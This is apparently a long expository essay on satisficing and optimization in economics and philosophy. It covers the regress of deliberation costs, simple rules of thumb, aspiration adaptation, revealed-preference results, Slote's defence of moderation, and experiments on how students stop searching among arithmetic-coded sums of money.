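One reply is that the higher levels hardly matter. Solving F(P) exactly saves the driver 49 minutes compared with not planning at all, but only about 40 seconds compared with following her colleague's habit, so she has little reason to think about F²(P). Conlisk recommended that economists stop at F(P) in practice, because the later questions seem too convoluted to describe anyone's behaviour. But he regarded this as a compromise, and he saw no obvious reason why someone who can't solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often harder.

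The stakes also need not shrink from one level to the next. The philosopher Jon Elster argued in 1979 that unless someone can prove the error shrinks at each step, the chooser might as well stop calculating as close to the action as possible. The stakes do shrink for the driver, because it was easy to describe how planning improves a route. A student deciding how long to think about her choice of career has no formula for how more thought would improve it, and she may be as badly wrong about how long to think as about which career to choose.

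Lipman replied with a mathematical analysis of whether the sequence of problems can converge, so that going up another level changes nothing. If it does, an economist can describe the chooser as optimizing without leaving out any of the time or effort spent thinking. Conlisk mentions this result but sees no reason to expect that such sequences will often converge, or that the limit would describe a problem any real decision maker faces. A proof that the limit exists would not give the driver a way to find it before her shift begins.

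The more practical way out is to let somebody else do the thinking, as in bounded optimality. The driver's firm could spend the ten minutes once and tell her to plan for seven. Over 250 working days, she would save nearly three hours compared with the five-minute habit. This works because her routes are much alike from one day to the next. Conlisk set out what has to hold for a chooser to drift towards the best amount of deliberation by adapting:

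- The problems must stay complex enough for deliberation to remain costly.
- The best amount of deliberation must be the same every time.
- The chooser must actually get there.

He thought these conditions could easily fail to hold. In December, the driver may have 40 parcels, and then the seven-minute figure is probably wrong. The firm also had to decide how much to study the question, so its own deliberation is subject to the regress, though the effort is spread over many days.

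Evolution and market competition escape the regress, because neither involves deliberation, but they may miss the optimum. In the lecture on rationality as process and product, Simon noted that a system moving towards a stable state may settle at a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse although a large one would make them better. If the environment keeps changing, the system may not be near any stable state. Conlisk adds that selection acts more weakly on people than on firms, since firms often fail for lack of profits but people seldom die from making suboptimal purchases.

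Satisficers can get an aspiration level without starting a regress of their own, because the regress comes from requiring that every step be the best available. Someone who takes her level from a friend or from habit, and changes it if it works badly, doesn't require that, so she can stop wherever she likes.

The regress is therefore a reason to doubt the process claim, at least if the chooser is supposed to optimize her own thinking as well. The cost claim could still be true of a particular rule, since the driver's colleague could have settled on seven minutes by luck. But the argument removes a general reason to expect rules to be optimal, so whether a rule is optimal has to be checked case by case.

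### Problems nobody can solve, and outcomes nobody has listed

Artinger and colleagues think that the two sides have often been talking about different situations. They separate them by what the chooser knows.

| Situation | What the chooser knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Every option, every possible outcome and the probabilities | Roulette |
| Ambiguity | Every option and outcome, but not the probabilities | Drawing a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours |
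| Intractability | Enough to define the best choice, but there are too many possibilities to work through | Chess |
| Uncertainty | Only some of the possible outcomes | Planning a picnic |

Economists often use "uncertainty" for the second row. This section follows Artinger and colleagues, who use it only for the last row, where the chooser can't list everything that might happen. The picnic is Savage's own example of a decision outside his theory.

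Under risk, they accept the standard view. If the chooser can examine all the options without spending time, effort or money, settling for less than the best is a mistake, and if she has to search, the optimal rule often takes the form of an aspiration level. They hold that under intractability and uncertainty, no kind of strategy is better in general, and that the only way to judge a rule is to test it against its rivals in the environment where people use it.

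Comparing chess with noughts and crosses shows what intractability adds. In classical game theory, they are the same kind of game, and a perfect player would find both trivial. According to Bendor, whose argument Callebaut reports, a theory of bounded rationality matches classical theory for noughts and crosses, because any normal adult can play it perfectly, but differs for chess, where predicting a game requires knowing how good the players are.

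Simon saw two ways to handle an intractable problem. One can simplify the world until its optimum becomes computable, or keep a more realistic picture and look for a satisfactory solution. He had taken the first approach himself in 1960, when he and three colleagues studied how a factory should adjust its output and workforce as demand fluctuates. They assumed that every cost was a quadratic function, which has no powers higher than squares. The optimal rule then became a simple linear formula that needed only average expected sales. This rule was optimal for the simplified factory but at best satisfactory for the real one. In his Nobel lecture, Simon counted both approaches as satisficing and said that neither is better in general.

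This partly supports the economists' position, since it allows satisficers to optimize inside a model. But satisficers can't then say that the result is optimal in the world. To show that, they would have to know how much worse the simplification made the result, which means comparing it with the solution they were unable to compute.

Artinger and colleagues have a second argument, which doesn't depend on the cost of thinking. They claim that a simple rule can do better than a complex one even if computation is free. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

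error = bias² + variance + irreducible error.

A method's bias is how far off its predictions are on average, and its variance is how much they change with the data it learns from. Suppose a baker wants to predict daily demand for a new loaf, which has a true average of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Her rule of thumb is to predict 110, which gives a squared bias of 100 and no variance. If she instead predicts the average of her first n days of sales, there is no bias, but the variance is 900/n. After four days the variance is 225, so the rule of thumb is better. The two methods are equal after nine days, and after 36 days the sales average is clearly better.

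Real rules of thumb sometimes do better in this way. Many marketing managers predict that a customer will buy again only if the last purchase was recent enough. In 2008, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim set out to show, with data from three industries, that a statistical model predicts better, but the managers' rule did at least as well. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), whose work Artinger and colleagues cite, found on 63 datasets that the advantage of simple rules disappears as the amount of data grows, just as the baker's advantage did.

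These results support simple rules more clearly than they support satisficing. The marketing rule has a cut-off, which Artinger and colleagues count as an aspiration level, but it sorts customers rather than searching for an option that is good enough. The argument also assumes, as they acknowledge, that the future resembles the data. If a rival bakery opens across the road, neither the baker's rule nor her average is reliable.

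Artinger and colleagues argue that the baker can't turn uncertainty back into risk by calculating the best trade-off between bias and variance, as an optimizer might suggest, because she would need to know the true average to know the bias of her rule. She could instead keep back some of her data and test both methods on it, as they recommend. But picking the method that scores best is also a maximization, over a short list of rules instead of over numbers of loaves. So their position rules out calculating the optimal rule in advance but allows choosing the best of the rules one has tried.

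### Raising one goal at a time

Simon's chooser sets a separate aspiration level for each goal when she can't say how much of one is worth giving up for another. The economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten developed this into a theory of aspiration adaptation in 1962, and Selten returned to it in 1998. In their theory, if no option meets every level, the chooser lowers one. If some option does, she tries to raise one, in an order that depends on what matters most to her at that point. When she can't raise any level further, she takes the option that meets them all.

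Suppose a vet is choosing between three ways to run her practice.

| Plan | Annual profit | Free days a week |
|---|---|---|
| Long hours | $80,000 | 1 |
| Medium hours | $60,000 | 2 |
| Short hours | $50,000 | 3 |

She changes her levels in steps of $10,000 or one day. She starts at $40,000 and one free day, which every plan meets. A second free day matters most to her, so she raises that level first, and the plan with long hours drops out. Next she raises the profit level to $50,000 and then to $60,000, after which only the plan with medium hours remains. No plan offers $70,000 with two free days or $60,000 with three, so she stops. She has chosen medium hours without asking how many dollars a free day is worth.

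An economist could still try to infer an exchange rate. The vet chose medium hours over short hours, so she seems to value the third free day at less than $10,000. But suppose she had started by aiming higher, for $70,000 and three free days. No plan meets both goals. If she lowers her profit goal first, to $60,000 and then to $50,000, she ends up with short hours. Now she seems to value the third day at more than $10,000. The plans and her priorities could be the same in both cases, so the inferred rate depends on the goals she started with.

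This supports the view that the procedure is different. It also makes the choice look rather arbitrary, and an adviser might want the vet to notice that she would have chosen differently if she had been more optimistic that morning. But with steps of this size, Selten's procedure does protect her from choosing a plan when another is better for one goal and at least as good for the other.

### How dealers price used cars

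In 2016, Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer tested the two approaches on an online market for used cars. A dealer doesn't know who will look at a car, what they would pay, or what competitors will do next week. Artinger and colleagues report that virtually all the dealers set prices by a rule like Simon's. They started with a high price, kept it fixed for a set time, and then lowered it, usually by a predetermined amount. They repeated this until the car sold.

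The rival was an equilibrium model that economist Hal Varian published in 1980. In this model, some buyers compare every price and go to the cheapest seller, while others buy wherever they happen to be. A seller wants a low price to attract the first group but a high price to profit from the second. Competitors would undercut any price they could predict, so each seller draws prices at random from a distribution balanced so that no other price would earn more. The model explains why the same product sells at different prices, and it fitted the average and spread of prices in the car market well.

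It did not describe how the price of a single car changed over time. Sellers who draw prices at random would raise them as well as lower them, but the dealers started high, held the price for a while and then cut it in steps. The rule also explains what Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox", in which a dealer offers two nearly identical cars at different prices because one has been on the lot longer and has already been marked down.

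So two very different accounts of the individual dealer can give much the same picture of the market. The study is good evidence against the process claim, at least in the form of Varian's equilibrium, but its implications for the cost claim are less clear. Dealers with more competitors nearby and more people living around them kept each price for a shorter time. This makes sense, because a dealer finds out sooner that a price is too high when more buyers are looking. But one would also expect this of a dealer who chose the waiting time to maximize profit. To refute the cost claim, one would have to show that dealers could have earned more with other starting prices, waiting times or reductions.

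It is harder to explain as optimization why a dealer cuts the price of an older listing but not of its twin, a seemingly identical car listed later. If a car hasn't sold for a month, that is evidence about demand for its twin as well, and a dealer who used all his information would probably reduce both prices. But the older car may have a fault that buyers can see and that isn't recorded in the data.

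The same ambiguity appears in a 2020 study of taxi drivers by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Perke Jacobs. They compared how well two utility models and four simple rules predicted when drivers would end their shifts. For the vast majority of drivers, the best predictor was a rule of stopping after a fixed number of hours or at a fixed income. They also found that a driver's hourly earnings were barely predictable. But a maximizer who expects to earn about the same in every coming hour may also work fixed hours. Stopping at a fixed income is harder to defend as maximizing, because a driver who gets a few lucky fares goes home early.

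### When repeated satisficing finds the best option

Many choices recur, and a chooser can learn from how each one turned out. In 2009, Jonathan Bendor, Sunil Kumar and David Siegel published a mathematical model of satisficing with explicit aspirations. They found that satisficing leads to optimal behaviour in the long run in one class of problems, and to sensible but not optimal behaviour in the rest.

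A commuter, for example, can find the better of two roads without estimating any probabilities. She is satisfied if she gets to work within 40 minutes, and she switches roads only after an unsatisfactory trip. Suppose the ring road always gets her there within 40 minutes and the high street does so 60 percent of the time. If she starts on the high street, she will eventually have a slow trip, switch to the ring road, and stay with it for good.

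Now suppose roadworks reduce the ring road's success rate to 90 percent. She switches away from it after one trip in ten, and from the high street after four in ten. In the long run she takes the ring road on 80 percent of days and arrives on time on 84 percent. Always taking the ring road would get her there on time on 90 percent of days, but she keeps abandoning it after bad luck.

Her choice of road depends heavily on her aspiration level. If she were content with anything under two hours, both roads would always satisfy her, and she would stay with whichever she tried first, even if it took twice as long as the other. Neither would ever satisfy her if she insisted on 15 minutes, so she would alternate between them forever. Simon's moving level helps with both problems, but a level that keeps rising may also make her leave the best road once she has found it.

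An optimizer would do better on the 90 percent road by counting successes and failures before deciding. Whether counting is worth the effort depends on how many mornings she has left to use the answer and whether the traffic stays the same. If traffic changes, a satisficer who keeps switching has the advantage of noticing if the high street improves.

### Does robust satisficing escape maximization?

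In 2011, the psychologist Barry Schwartz, the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim and the physician Cliff Dacso proposed another standard, robust satisficing, for choosers who can't reliably estimate the probabilities of what might happen. The chooser decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that would achieve it under the widest range of circumstances.

To apply this, one needs an estimate of how each option will turn out and a measure of how far wrong the estimate could be. An option's robustness is the largest error that still leaves the outcome acceptable. Suppose a farmer expects maize to bring in $100,000 in a normal season, and $30,000 less for every inch by which the rain falls short. Sorghum would bring in $80,000, and $10,000 less per inch. If he needs $50,000 to keep the farm, maize will earn enough with a shortfall of up to about 1.7 inches and sorghum with a shortfall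 of up to 3, so he should plant sorghum. If he needs $85,000, sorghum won't earn enough even with normal rain, but maize will if the shortfall is no more than half an inch.

The farmer can't maximize his expected income, because he has no probabilities for the rain. But he does score every crop and pick the one with the highest score, so he maximizes robustness. The process claim is true of him. He isn't satisficing in Simon's sense, since he has to compare all of his crops.

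In this example, the farmer also does what an ordinary maximizer would do if she cared only about reaching $50,000. Sorghum brings in enough in every season that maize does, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are. This holds because drought is the threat to both crops. If the threat to sorghum were insects instead, the farmer would have to decide how many insects count as an error of the same size as an inch of missing rain. It is hard to see how he could do that without some idea of which is more likely, and he would then be using the probabilities he was trying to avoid.

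Some evidence suggests that animals choose in a similar way. Callebaut describes a 2005 paper by Yohay Carmel and Ben-Haim that compares optimizing and robust-satisficing models of how animals forage. Many of the studies it cites tend to fit the robust-satisficing model better. But Callebaut points out that researchers have often made an optimal-foraging model fit the data by adding another factor, so a better fit with existing data does little to show which model is right.

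The farmer could also satisfice about robustness. He might decide to accept any crop that would still bring in $50,000 after a two-inch shortfall, and go through the seed catalogue until he found one. If the first such crop was sorghum, he would plant it without finding out whether millet would survive a worse drought.

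## Whether every choice maximizes something, and whether one can rationally take less than the best

Someone can accept that people don't calculate the best time to stop searching and still defend the representation claim, which requires only that some function fits people's choices. How informative the claim is depends on what an observer can see.

### Three flats

Suppose a letting agency has three flats, which a tenant would score at 70 (Ash Street), 85 (Birch Street) and 90 (Cedar Street). The agency always shows its available flats in alphabetical order, and the tenant takes the first one that meets her aspiration level of 80.

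| Flats available | Flat she takes |
|---|---|
| Ash, Birch | Birch |
| Ash, Cedar | Cedar |
| Birch, Cedar | Birch |
| Ash, Birch, Cedar | Birch |

A maximizer who liked Birch best, then Cedar, then Ash would make exactly these choices. A ranking like this can be built for any number of flats by placing the satisfactory ones at the top, in the order she sees them, and the others below. A satisficer who always searches in the same order therefore makes the same choices as some utility maximizer, as Dean (2017) points out in *Search and Satisficing*. But the ranking that fits this tenant's choices isn't her own, since she would score Cedar above Birch.

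Now suppose the agency shows the flats in a different order each time, and the observer doesn't know the order. Another tenant takes Ash over Birch, Birch over Cedar, and Cedar over Ash. No ranking without ties fits these choices, because Ash would have to rank above Birch, Birch above Cedar, and Cedar above Ash. But she could be a satisficer who finds all three flats good enough and each time took the one she saw first. Dean notes that an explanation of this kind fits any choices. We only have to assume that every option is good enough and that the chosen one came first.

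So if the order is unknown and free to vary, no choice could count against the hypothesis that someone satisfices. Maximization is no easier to refute if we allow ties, because a maximizer who values all three flats equally may also take any of them. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) proposed avoiding this problem by recording which option people would choose at each moment during their search.

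### Choosing from a list

An observer who sees the order of the options can learn more. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) studied choosers who meet their options one after another. In their model, a list is a sequence of different options, and a choice rule picks one option from every possible list. Their satisficer has a fixed threshold and takes the last option if none reaches it.

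They asked which rules have a property they call partition independence. A rule has this property if choosing from a whole list always gives the same result as cutting the list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners. They proved that a rule has this property if and only if deleting an option the chooser didn't take never changes the choice.

Their main result is that a rule has these properties exactly when it maximizes a ranking, possibly with ties, and for each group of tied options either always takes the first or always takes the last. Satisficing has two such groups. The satisfactory options tie at the top, and the chooser takes the first of them. The unsatisfactory options tie at the bottom, and she takes the last of them if none is satisfactory.

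This version of the representation claim is more informative because some rules don't satisfy it. For example, suppose a tenant keeps viewing flats as long as each is better than the one before, and takes the last flat before a decline. If the flats score 60, 55 and 90, she takes the 60. Without the 55, she would have taken the 90. Removing a flat she didn't take changes her choice, so no ranking with ties broken by position describes her choices.

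The result also settles which ranking to use, because only one fits. For our tenant, it ranks Birch and Cedar equally. We can learn from her choices which flats are good enough for her, but not which of those she would enjoy more. We can sometimes learn a little about her own scores too. If she passes over Ash and takes Cedar while her level stays the same, Cedar must score higher than Ash. Rubinstein and Salant (2011), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, developed a general framework for recovering people's underlying preferences from choices that vary with circumstances, and applied it to satisficing.

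All this assumes a fixed threshold, but the aspiration level of Simon's satisficer changes. Suppose a tenant starts with an aspiration level of 80 and lowers it by 10 after each flat she rejects. From a list of flats scoring 60, 75 and 85, in that order, she rejects the 60 and takes the 75. Without the 60, she would have rejected the 75 and taken the 85. A flat she rejected has affected her choice, so the representation fails.

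As with the tenant whose lease was ending, we could repair the ranking by letting it depend on when she sees each flat, but only if her level doesn't depend on how good the earlier flats were. Suppose she lowers her level only after seeing a flat below 65. From 60, 75 and 85 she still takes the 75, but from 68, 75 and 85 she takes the 85. The second and third flats are the same in both lists, yet she chooses differently between them. To fit both choices, the ranking would also have to depend on the flats she had already seen.

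People may also decide where to look in ways that break the representation. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal with seven papers to choose from and time to read only three. About 39 percent said they would read the first three, and 19 percent the first, the middle one and the last. Only 14 percent would have read paper 5. With nine papers, paper 5 would have been in the middle, and more students might have read it. Adding two papers could therefore raise its chance of publication, which can't happen under any rule that satisfies partition independence. The students saw only the seven-paper list, so this is an extrapolation.

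Order effects like these need not be mistakes. Salant models a choice rule as a simple machine that reads options one at a time, and measures the rule's complexity by the number of internal states the machine needs. Any rule less complex than utility maximization responds to how the options are presented. The rules that best balance utility against complexity are satisficing procedures that depend on what the chooser has already seen. So a form of the cost claim can be true of a chooser whose choices don't fit any strict ranking of the options.

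### When "good enough" depends on the alternatives

So far, the tenant's level hasn't depended on which flats are on offer, but many people judge flats by comparing them. If three flats score 85, 72 and 30, the first two might both seem good. If the flat scoring 30 were no longer available, only the one scoring 85 might seem good.

This breaks one of the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow used in 1959 to characterize utility maximization. Under that condition, an option acceptable in a large set must remain acceptable in any smaller set that contains it. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) builds a theory of satisficing by weakening the condition, and shows that this is equivalent to dropping the assumption that choosers fully perceive their own preferences.

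In *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior*, the philosopher Robert van Rooij (2011) asked what kind of ranking such a chooser would have. In the standard theory, preferences form a weak order, which is a ranking with ties. If x ties with y and y ties with z, then x ties with z. Van Rooij repeats a counterexample by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Someone might not care whether his coffee contains 100 or 101 grains of sugar, or 101 or 102, and so on up to 5,000, but he would probably care about the difference between 100 and 5,000.

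Luce's alternative, the semi-order, allows for differences too small to matter. The chooser prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + ε,

where u is the value of an option and ε is the smallest difference that counts. Suppose ε is 10 and three flats are worth 80, 86 and 92. The tenant is indifferent between the 80 and the 86, and between the 86 and the 92, but prefers the 92 to the 80.

Van Rooij showed how to get a semi-order from judgments of what is good instead of what is best. The chooser sorts the options in each set into those that are clearly good, those that are clearly bad, and the rest. The sorting has to obey four conditions:

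- No option is both good and bad.
- If x is in a higher group than y in one set, x is never in a lower group than y in another.
- If a set contains both a good and a bad option, so does every larger set that includes it.
- If x is good and y is bad in a large set, any smaller set that contains both also has something good and something bad in it.

We then call x better than y if x is good and y is bad when they are the only two options. When all three flats are available, the tenant can call the 92 good, the 80 bad and the 86 neither, but when only the 86 and the 92 are available, she sees no contrast between them.

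Numbers can still describe her preferences, but only if we add a threshold to the scale. "Maximizing" now means taking an option that no other beats by more than ε. Someone who maximizes in this weaker sense can still lose out gradually. She wouldn't mind swapping the 92 for the 86, and then the 86 for the 80, but she would then wish she had the 92 back. She also differs from Simon's satisficer, because she must know what else is available to judge whether a flat is good enough. Van Rooij sets fixed standards of acceptability aside as uninteresting, so his results don't cover the simplest kind of satisficing.

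### What a fitted function leaves out

Milton Friedman, in the passage that Artinger and colleagues quote, argued that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts accurately enough for its purpose, however unrealistic its assumptions. The ranking of Birch, Cedar, Ash passes this test until the agency changes the order in which it shows them. If it shows Cedar first, the tenant takes Cedar, as anyone who knew her procedure would have predicted, but the ranking predicts Birch. The ranking also implies that if she were living in Cedar, she would gladly exchange it for Birch. It fitted her earlier choices only because it reflected the agency's alphabetical order.

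The function that assigns 1 to flats scoring at least 80 and 0 to the rest is better, because it still works if the order of the flats changes. But maximizing it is very different from maximizing the score. Suppose the landlord of the Birch flat offers to install a new kitchen, which would raise its score from 85 to 95, if the tenant spends an hour choosing the tiles. A tenant who maximizes her score, and values an hour at much less than 10 points, agrees. A tenant who maximizes the two-valued function gains nothing from a better kitchen, so she won't spend even a minute on it. She would, however, spend time on an improvement that raised the Ash flat's score from 70 to 80.

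Both choosers maximize something, so the representation claim is true of both, and we can't use it to determine whether a chooser will keep pushing for a higher score. To find that out, we would have to see what the chooser gives up for improvements above 80.

A function that is constant above 80 also gives the tenant no reason to refuse the better of two satisfactory flats if someone hands her the keys. Philosophers have argued about a more extreme character, who knowingly turns down something better that she could have without giving anything up.

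### Declining a free snack

In a 1984 symposium, the philosopher Michael Slote began defending people who take less than the best, and he developed the defence in a 1989 book. *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (Slote, 1985) describes an office worker in mid-afternoon who has a refrigerator full of free snacks next to his desk. He isn't hungry, but he isn't full either, and he knows he would enjoy a chocolate bar. He isn't on a diet, short of time or worried about spoiling his dinner. He doesn't take the chocolate because he is fine as he is.

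Since the stakes here are tiny, Slote added the example of a fairy-tale hero who can wish for anything and asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. The hero admits that he would be better off with more, but when asked whether he is sure, he sticks to his wish. Slote doesn't think we find such a hero irrational.

Slote calls this trait moderation and treats it as an end in itself. The Epicureans, by contrast, recommended modest desires as a way to get more pleasure overall, which would make moderation a method of maximizing. Slote's moderate person isn't an ascetic either, because he wants to be well off up to a point and would choose great wealth over poverty.

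A version of the representation claim can be used to object that the worker is still maximizing, because he most prefers not to have the chocolate. Slote replied that someone who dies to save others also does what he most prefers, in the sense that a function fitted to his choices gives that act the highest value. It would be absurd to conclude that he was pursuing his own greatest good. What a person wants can differ from what is good for that person, and a function that fits choices may measure only what the person wants.

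This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the representation claim. But it shows only that people can choose less than the best for themselves, not that they can do so rationally.

### Pettit's objection

Philip Pettit, Slote's opponent in the 1984 symposium, granted that the moderate person has a reason for his choice, since what he chooses is good enough. But Pettit argued that this person has no reason to choose it over the better option, because the better option is also good enough.

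One of Slote's two replies was that we often choose something without having a reason to prefer it. If we couldn't, we would be like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. This reply is weak because the donkey has no reason to prefer either pile, whereas the office worker does seem to have a reason to prefer the chocolate, since he would enjoy it.

The better reply is that reasons can depend on a person's concerns. To a moderate person, the fact that great wealth is much more than he needs counts against it. This won't persuade a maximizer, but that doesn't make the reason illusory, any more than an egoist's indifference makes reasons to help others illusory.

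Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, argues that replies like this change the subject. He considers situations in which the chooser knows all the options and how they rank, so that ignorance is no excuse, and separates two kinds of people who take less than the best:

- A motivated submaximizer wants as much of some good as possible but has a competing consideration. For example, getting more might violate someone's rights, or harm her family.
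- A satisficer, in Tucker's strict sense, aims at a certain amount of the good and no more, purely for its own sake.

If the moderate person counts "more than I need" as a reason against wealth, he looks more like a motivated submaximizer. That gives Pettit the reason he asked for, but the case no longer shows that anyone can rationally take less without a reason against taking more. Tucker thinks that defenders and critics have partly been talking past each other because of this. He argues that the main objections to strict satisficing fail, but he also finds no good argument for it, and he calls the result a kind of stalemate.

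Another objection is that knowingly choosing the worse option is weakness of will, which the philosopher Donald Davidson described roughly as doing one thing while believing that another would be better. Slote replied that the objection confuses an action with its results. The hero of the fairy tale believes a bigger wish would leave him better off, but he doesn't believe he ought to have made it, so he isn't acting against his own judgment. This answers the charge of weakness, but someone who thinks he ought to have wished for more will still say his judgment is mistaken.

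### Settling for less in order to do well overall

In 1995, David Schmidtz argued that satisficing can be rational as part of a larger plan. People have local goals, such as finding a flat, and broader ones, such as having a good life. A doctoral student may satisfice about housing to do well overall, taking the first decent flat because more viewings would take time from her thesis. Her broader goals may also conflict, with no common scale for comparing them, so that she has to accept less of one than she could get for the sake of another.

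In 1998 Michael Byron argued that satisficing offers no separate standard of rationality. If settling for less serves the chooser's wider aims, it is a means of doing the best she can. If it doesn't, she has a reason to take the better option and no reason against it, so refusing it is irrational.

How strong the dilemma is depends on what may count as a wider aim. If having only what one needs can be an ultimate aim, Byron's optimizer could also leave the chocolate in the refrigerator. If it can't, someone has to explain why people may value tidiness or tradition for its own sake but may not value having only what they need in the same way.

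Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan pointed out in 1986 that a person might do best overall by making a habit of aiming for "good enough" without thinking about the larger goal. The habit would sometimes lead her to refuse things she would have been better off taking. The overall benefit can make the habit rational, but it doesn't show that each refusal is a good choice on its own.

James Dreier argued in 2004 that satisficing makes sense in ethics but not as a general account of rational choice. We can judge an act from more than one moral standpoint. A woman who gives a tenth of her income to charity may have done all that duty requires, even though giving a fifth would do more good. But a judgment about what it is rational to do, all things considered, is supposed to include every reason, so there is no further standpoint from which less than the best could be enough. Dreier's argument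 leaves room for Slote's proposal that an act is morally right if its consequences are good enough, but it counts against his example of the office worker.

### Stopping a search and refusing a better option

Most of these arguments don't apply to ordinary satisficing. According to Tucker, philosophers broadly agree that someone who doesn't know all her options may take the best one she knows of, provided it is good enough. Pettit, Schmidtz and Byron all accept this. The tenant who stops at a flat scoring 85 hasn't found a better one to reject.

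Slote's version of the house seller is harder to classify. The seller has a firm bid of $80,000, and the buyer doesn't expect an answer for several days. He would lose nothing by waiting and might get a higher bid, but he accepts at once. He doesn't know of a better buyer, but he knows that waiting, which is also one of his options, is better in expectation. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a $90,000 bid, waiting is worth $81,000. So Pettit's objection applies to him even though his search is unfinished.

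| Case | What the chooser knows | Whether Pettit's objection applies |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant stops because another viewing would cost more than it is likely to gain | No better option | No |
| The seller accepts $80,000 although waiting is free | Waiting has a higher expected value | Yes |
| A seller holds firm bids of $80,000 and $90,000 and takes the lower | A better bid | Yes |
| The office worker declines the chocolate | He would enjoy it | Yes, if the enjoyment would be good for him |
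| A genie grants any level of well-being, with no upper limit | Every wish has a better alternative | Yes, but to every possible wish |

In the genie's case, one cannot maximize, because there is no highest level to choose. Roy Sorensen has argued that any wish would therefore be irrational, but many philosophers think it is reasonable to pick some very high level and stop. The case is a good argument for having a standard of "enough" when there is no best option. It doesn't help the office worker, who can choose the best option by eating the chocolate.

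Hardly anyone defends taking the lower of two firm bids. Slote, like Simon, thinks the seller may take the higher one. He says that holding out for more might seem greedy, but accepting a higher bid that has already been made doesn't, and the seller may need the extra money one day.

A two-valued function fits these sellers if they break ties in favour of more money. Once they have $80,000 they don't go looking for $90,000, but they take it if it comes. The function doesn't explain the office worker's refusal. If he were indifferent above a certain level of comfort, he would have no more reason to leave the chocolate than to eat it. If he turns it down every afternoon, he must have some reason against eating it, even if only that he has already had enough.

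## Experiments on how people and language-model agents stop searching

The tenant's level of 80 could be a reservation value, calculated from the cost of a viewing and how much flats vary, or a rule of thumb she got from a friend. A reservation value falls when search costs rise and stays the same when there are simply more options. A rule of thumb may not fall in the first case, and it may change in the second. To find out which kind of level people use, experimenters have to record the search as well as its result, because a satisficer could have made any final choice by happening to see that option first.

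### Sums of money written as arithmetic

In 2011, Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin published an experiment in which students at New York University chose among sums of money written out as arithmetic, such as "four plus eight minus four" for $8. The experimenters knew which option was best, since everyone prefers more money to less, but the students had to work it out. They saw 10, 20 or 40 options at a time, each with three or seven additions and subtractions. The values followed an exponential distribution, so most were small and a few were large, with an average of about $4 and a maximum of $35. The students saw a graph of this distribution before they started.

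In the standard task, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38 percent of the time, and on average they earned $3.12 a round less than it was worth, a shortfall of 17 percent. They missed it in 7 percent of rounds when choosing among ten simple sums and in 65 percent when choosing among forty complicated ones.

A second task, with 76 students and 1,066 choice sets, recorded how they searched. A student could change her selection as often as she liked for up to two minutes. The computer picked a random moment within that time, and if the round was one of the two that counted for payment, she was paid whatever she had selected at that moment. She didn't learn which moment it was until the round ended, so she had an incentive to always keep the best sum she had found so far selected. Her changes of selection therefore show what she had found and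 when.

A satisficer who examines options one at a time should only switch to a better one. The students did this in about 90 percent of rounds, and 68 of the 76 did it clearly more consistently than someone clicking at random would. A satisficer should also keep searching until her selection reaches a certain level, then stop. Caplin, Dean and Martin estimated one such level for each type of choice set, allowing it to vary a little between decisions. These levels correctly described about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78 percent when they were complicated, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

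A rule of stopping after a fixed time fit the students' behavior poorly. Students who found a large sum straight away stopped quickly, while those who kept finding slightly better ones searched much longer.

| Options in the set | Estimated level, three operations | Estimated level, seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

The levels fall with complexity at every set size. The introduction to a draft of the paper states that they rise with complexity, and a summary line in Dean's lecture slides states that they rise with the cost of search, but both statements contradict the estimates they describe. Caplin and Dean (2010) report in *Enhanced Choice Experiments* that the levels fall, as does the economist P. J. Healy (2026) in *ExpEcon Methods*, course slides that reproduce the same figures.

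The cost claim predicts a fall, since a longer sum takes more effort to work out. But a student who got fed up with long sums and lowered her standards would behave the same way.

### Two results that don't fit optimal search

The levels also rise with the number of options, which reservation values shouldn't do. According to the formula for the reservation value, working out one simple sum would have to cost a student about 36 cents of the prize money at stake for $9.54 to be the best level with 10 options, and only about 8 cents for $15.54 to be the best level with 40. Yet the sums were no easier to add up when there were more of them. The levels also rose with set size in the standard task, so the unusual payment scheme doesn't explain the increase.

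Caplin, Dean and Martin suggest that people may search too much in large sets, perhaps because they expect to feel more regret there. The students may also have been following a habit from ordinary life, where we often don't know how good the options are and looking through more of a large set helps us find out. They didn't need to find this out in the experiment, because they had already seen the distribution. Or they may have held out for something near the best sum they expected to be on the screen. The best of ten such sums averages about $11.70 and the best of forty about $17.10, so a student who followed this rule would hold out for more in the larger set.

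The other awkward result comes from the second task, where searching became less worthwhile as a round went on because the moment that counted might already have passed. If J is the chance that it still lies ahead, a search that costs c effectively costs c/J. With the sums used here, the best level at which to stop falls by about $2.80 each time J halves, so an optimizing student should have become steadily more willing to settle for less.

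To test this, the experimenters compared decisions made at different times. Suppose a student stops with $10 after 20 seconds in one round but is still searching with $12 after 50 seconds in another. A falling level can't explain this contradiction, because a student who accepted $10 early on should also have accepted $12 later. A falling level could explain why she kept searching with $12 at 20 seconds but stopped with $10 at 50. So if levels fell, contradictions should have been rarer among pairs of decisions in which the student stopped early and searched on late than among all pairs. They were more common, at 32 percent compared with 24 percent.

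Weak evidence suggests that students responded to the payment scheme in a cruder way. Optimal levels are always lower in the second task than in the standard one, and the students' estimated levels were lower in four of the six types of choice set. Students also missed the best option in 44 percent of rounds in the second task, compared with 34 percent in the standard one, when each type of set counts equally. Some of that gap was due to the time limit, since another 29 students who did the standard task with a two-minute limit missed the best option in 40 percent of rounds.

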